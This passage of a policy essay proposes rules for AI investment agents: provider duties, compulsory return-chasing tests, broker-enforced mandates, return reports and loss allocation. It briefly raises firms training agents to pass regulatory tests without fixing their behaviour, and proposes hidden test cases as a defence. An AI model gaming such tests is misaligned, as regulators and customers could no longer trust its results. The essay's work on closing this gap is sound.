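Conflicts of interest still deserve attention because one SEC proposal could create new ones. The SEC's *Investment Adviser Performance-Based Compensation Modernization* (2026) would let advisers charge performance fees to more funds and to all accredited investors, most of whom qualify by income or wealth. Shaw reported the proposal on September 30 in *SEC rule would let investors take exam to qualify as accredited* (2026). Robert Pozen and Emily Gee object to one-sided performance fees in MarketWatch's *New SEC rules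 would fleece everyday investors to enrich Wall Street* (2026).

Suppose an adviser's agent manages $100,000 for a fee of 20% of any gain. If the portfolio is equally likely to gain or lose 10%, the average fee is $1,000. If it is equally likely to gain or lose 40%, the average fee rises to $4,000, though the client's average result before fees is zero in both cases. An adviser paid this way has a reason to prefer an agent that invests heavily in volatile recent winners. The adviser still owes the client a duty of care, and a fee that also fell after losses would weaken the incentive.

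Supervisors seem likely to keep looking for conflicts of interest. The SEC included fee conflicts and Regulation Best Interest in its examination priorities for 2027, as Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*.

### A duty on the companies that provide agents

Congress or the SEC could require any company whose agent selects investments for a customer to act in that customer's best interest. The company would need a reasonable basis for the agent's choices, and a gain last year shouldn't be enough. This standard often fails to catch human advisers who sincerely believe in their bad advice, but it should work better for agents because a supervisor can test them.

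The most serious objection to applying a duty designed for professional advisers is that AI companies might refuse to discuss money at all. Only about 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, and many of the rest could benefit from a program that tells them to build up some savings and buy an index fund. The duty could take that help away from people who have no alternative.

A regulator could avoid much of this by applying the duty only when an agent has permission to trade and chooses the investment. The duty wouldn't cover answering a question about index funds or placing an order for a fund the customer named. This would also treat competitors more equally. Mills reports that regulated firms say they can't offer the personalized help that unregulated AI platforms already provide.

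An agent can't trade in a US account without going through the broker, so the regulator could reach foreign companies by letting brokers connect only those outside agents whose providers have accepted the duty. But if a customer downloads a model such as Qwen and runs an agent at home, there is no provider to hold responsible. A ban on such agents would be hard to enforce and would stop people from using their own software with their own money. It seems better to let customers use them at their own risk, within the same account limits as any other agent.

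### Compulsory tests

A paired test measures return chasing directly. A regulator could require firms to run one before releasing an agent and after every significant change to it, to publish the result, and to keep the agent from trading on its own if its result exceeds a limit.

Firms are likely to object that detailed rules would slow innovation. FSOC (2026), the council of US financial regulators, reports that many participants in its March roundtable on AI wanted flexible, principles-based rules rather than prescriptive ones. SEC commissioner Peirce (2025) asked how to keep AI guidance from quickly going out of date.

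These concerns are reasonable, but they apply more to a rule about how to build a model than to a limit on how the agent behaves. Under such a limit, a firm could use any model, or change it every month, as long as last year's return had little influence on the agent's orders. The basic test is cheap to run, but staff, record keeping and independent checks would cost far more. Small firms could share a tester or use an agent already tested by someone else.

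Firms might also train an agent to pass the test without fixing its behavior, so the rule would have to require unpublished test cases and checks on live trades.

A broker can test the most popular customer-connected agents, but not every version, especially when customers add their own instructions. A regulator could help by running the same cases on many agents at once. Mills recommends that the FCA adopt AI tools that monitor risks across firms. These could also show whether agents at different brokers tend to buy the same fund after the same rise, which no single broker can see.

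### Default mandates and turnover caps

A broker could refuse to let any agent trade until the customer has chosen target weights, permitted products and a turnover cap. If an agent then tried to move the 60-year-old's savings into one technology fund, the broker's system would reject the order. The broker wouldn't need to find out whether the cause was a bad forecast, a flattering conversation or a model run from another country.

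Brokers already use similar technology, because the market access rule requires them to check orders automatically before the orders reach an exchange. Checking portfolio weights requires more information, but a broker knows what is in the account.

The limits should apply only to agents, because a customer who buys the technology fund by hand has at least decided on that trade, whereas one who tells an agent to make their money grow may not know about the trade until later. Many customers will object that it's their money and that they can buy the fund themselves in a few seconds, so they should be able to loosen the limits after a waiting period.

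Brokers may also worry that choosing weights for customers would count as advice. It might, so customers should choose the weights themselves. Until they do, the agent could by default buy only broad index funds. The SEC could state that enforcing limits a customer has chosen isn't a recommendation by the broker, which would remove a reason for brokers to avoid mandates.

The weaknesses of this measure are that most customers might switch the limits off, and those who keep them might choose bad ones. If a customer sets a target of 100% in technology funds after a rally, for example, the agent will follow a plan that chases returns.

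### Reports and advertising

Canadian rules have required firms to give clients money-weighted returns since 2016. A similar report for agentic accounts could correct the impression left by an agent's advertised return. Regular saving and the hindsight effect also influence the money-weighted return, so the report should compare the account with one that had the same deposits but followed the mandate.

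The earlier investor added $9,000 between a 40% gain and a 20% loss and ended with $8,320, a return of −15.5% a year. If the mandate had called for 60% in the fund and 40% in bonds that earned nothing, rebalanced yearly, following it would have left $9,011 from the same deposits, a return of −9.1% a year. So $691 of the $1,680 loss came from departing from the mandate. The rest came from the market and the timing of the deposits.

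Even this comparison depends partly on luck. An agent that breaks the mandate in a rising market will look good, and customers may switch to it. Reports should therefore cover several years where possible and show how far the account strayed from its targets, which doesn't depend on how prices moved.

Advertising can cause the same problem before the customer has an account. Agents are too new to have five-year records, so a firm can promote the one that had the best few months. Existing advertising rules cover brokers and advisers, but an AI company that is neither may not be covered. A regulator could bar all three from ranking agents by returns over less than a year, and require any longer record to include the agents they have dropped.

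The strongest objection is that this would keep true information from customers, who need some way to choose. In the United States, a ban on accurate advertising would also face a First Amendment challenge. A rule on presentation, like Israel's limit on displaying short-term returns, would be easier to defend. A broker could list agents by cost or test result and show past returns only when a customer asks.

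### Dividing the loss

These measures would also make it easier to decide who pays when something goes wrong. If the broker stores the mandate and checks every order, it should compensate the customer for losses caused by an order it should have refused. If the AI company misrepresented its agent, for example by advertising a test result from an older version, it should pay for the resulting losses. The customer would bear ordinary market losses within the mandate, and any losses after choosing to remove the limits.

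Suppose the 60-year-old's mandate called for 60% in broad stock funds and 40% in bonds. The technology fund halves while broad stock funds fall 20% and bonds stay flat. The mandate would have left the client with $352,000, but the account holds $200,000. The broker would owe the $152,000 difference for letting the order through, and the client would bear the remaining $48,000 of the loss. The broker would owe the same amount if an agent the client runs at home had sent the order, because the broker's check would still have failed.
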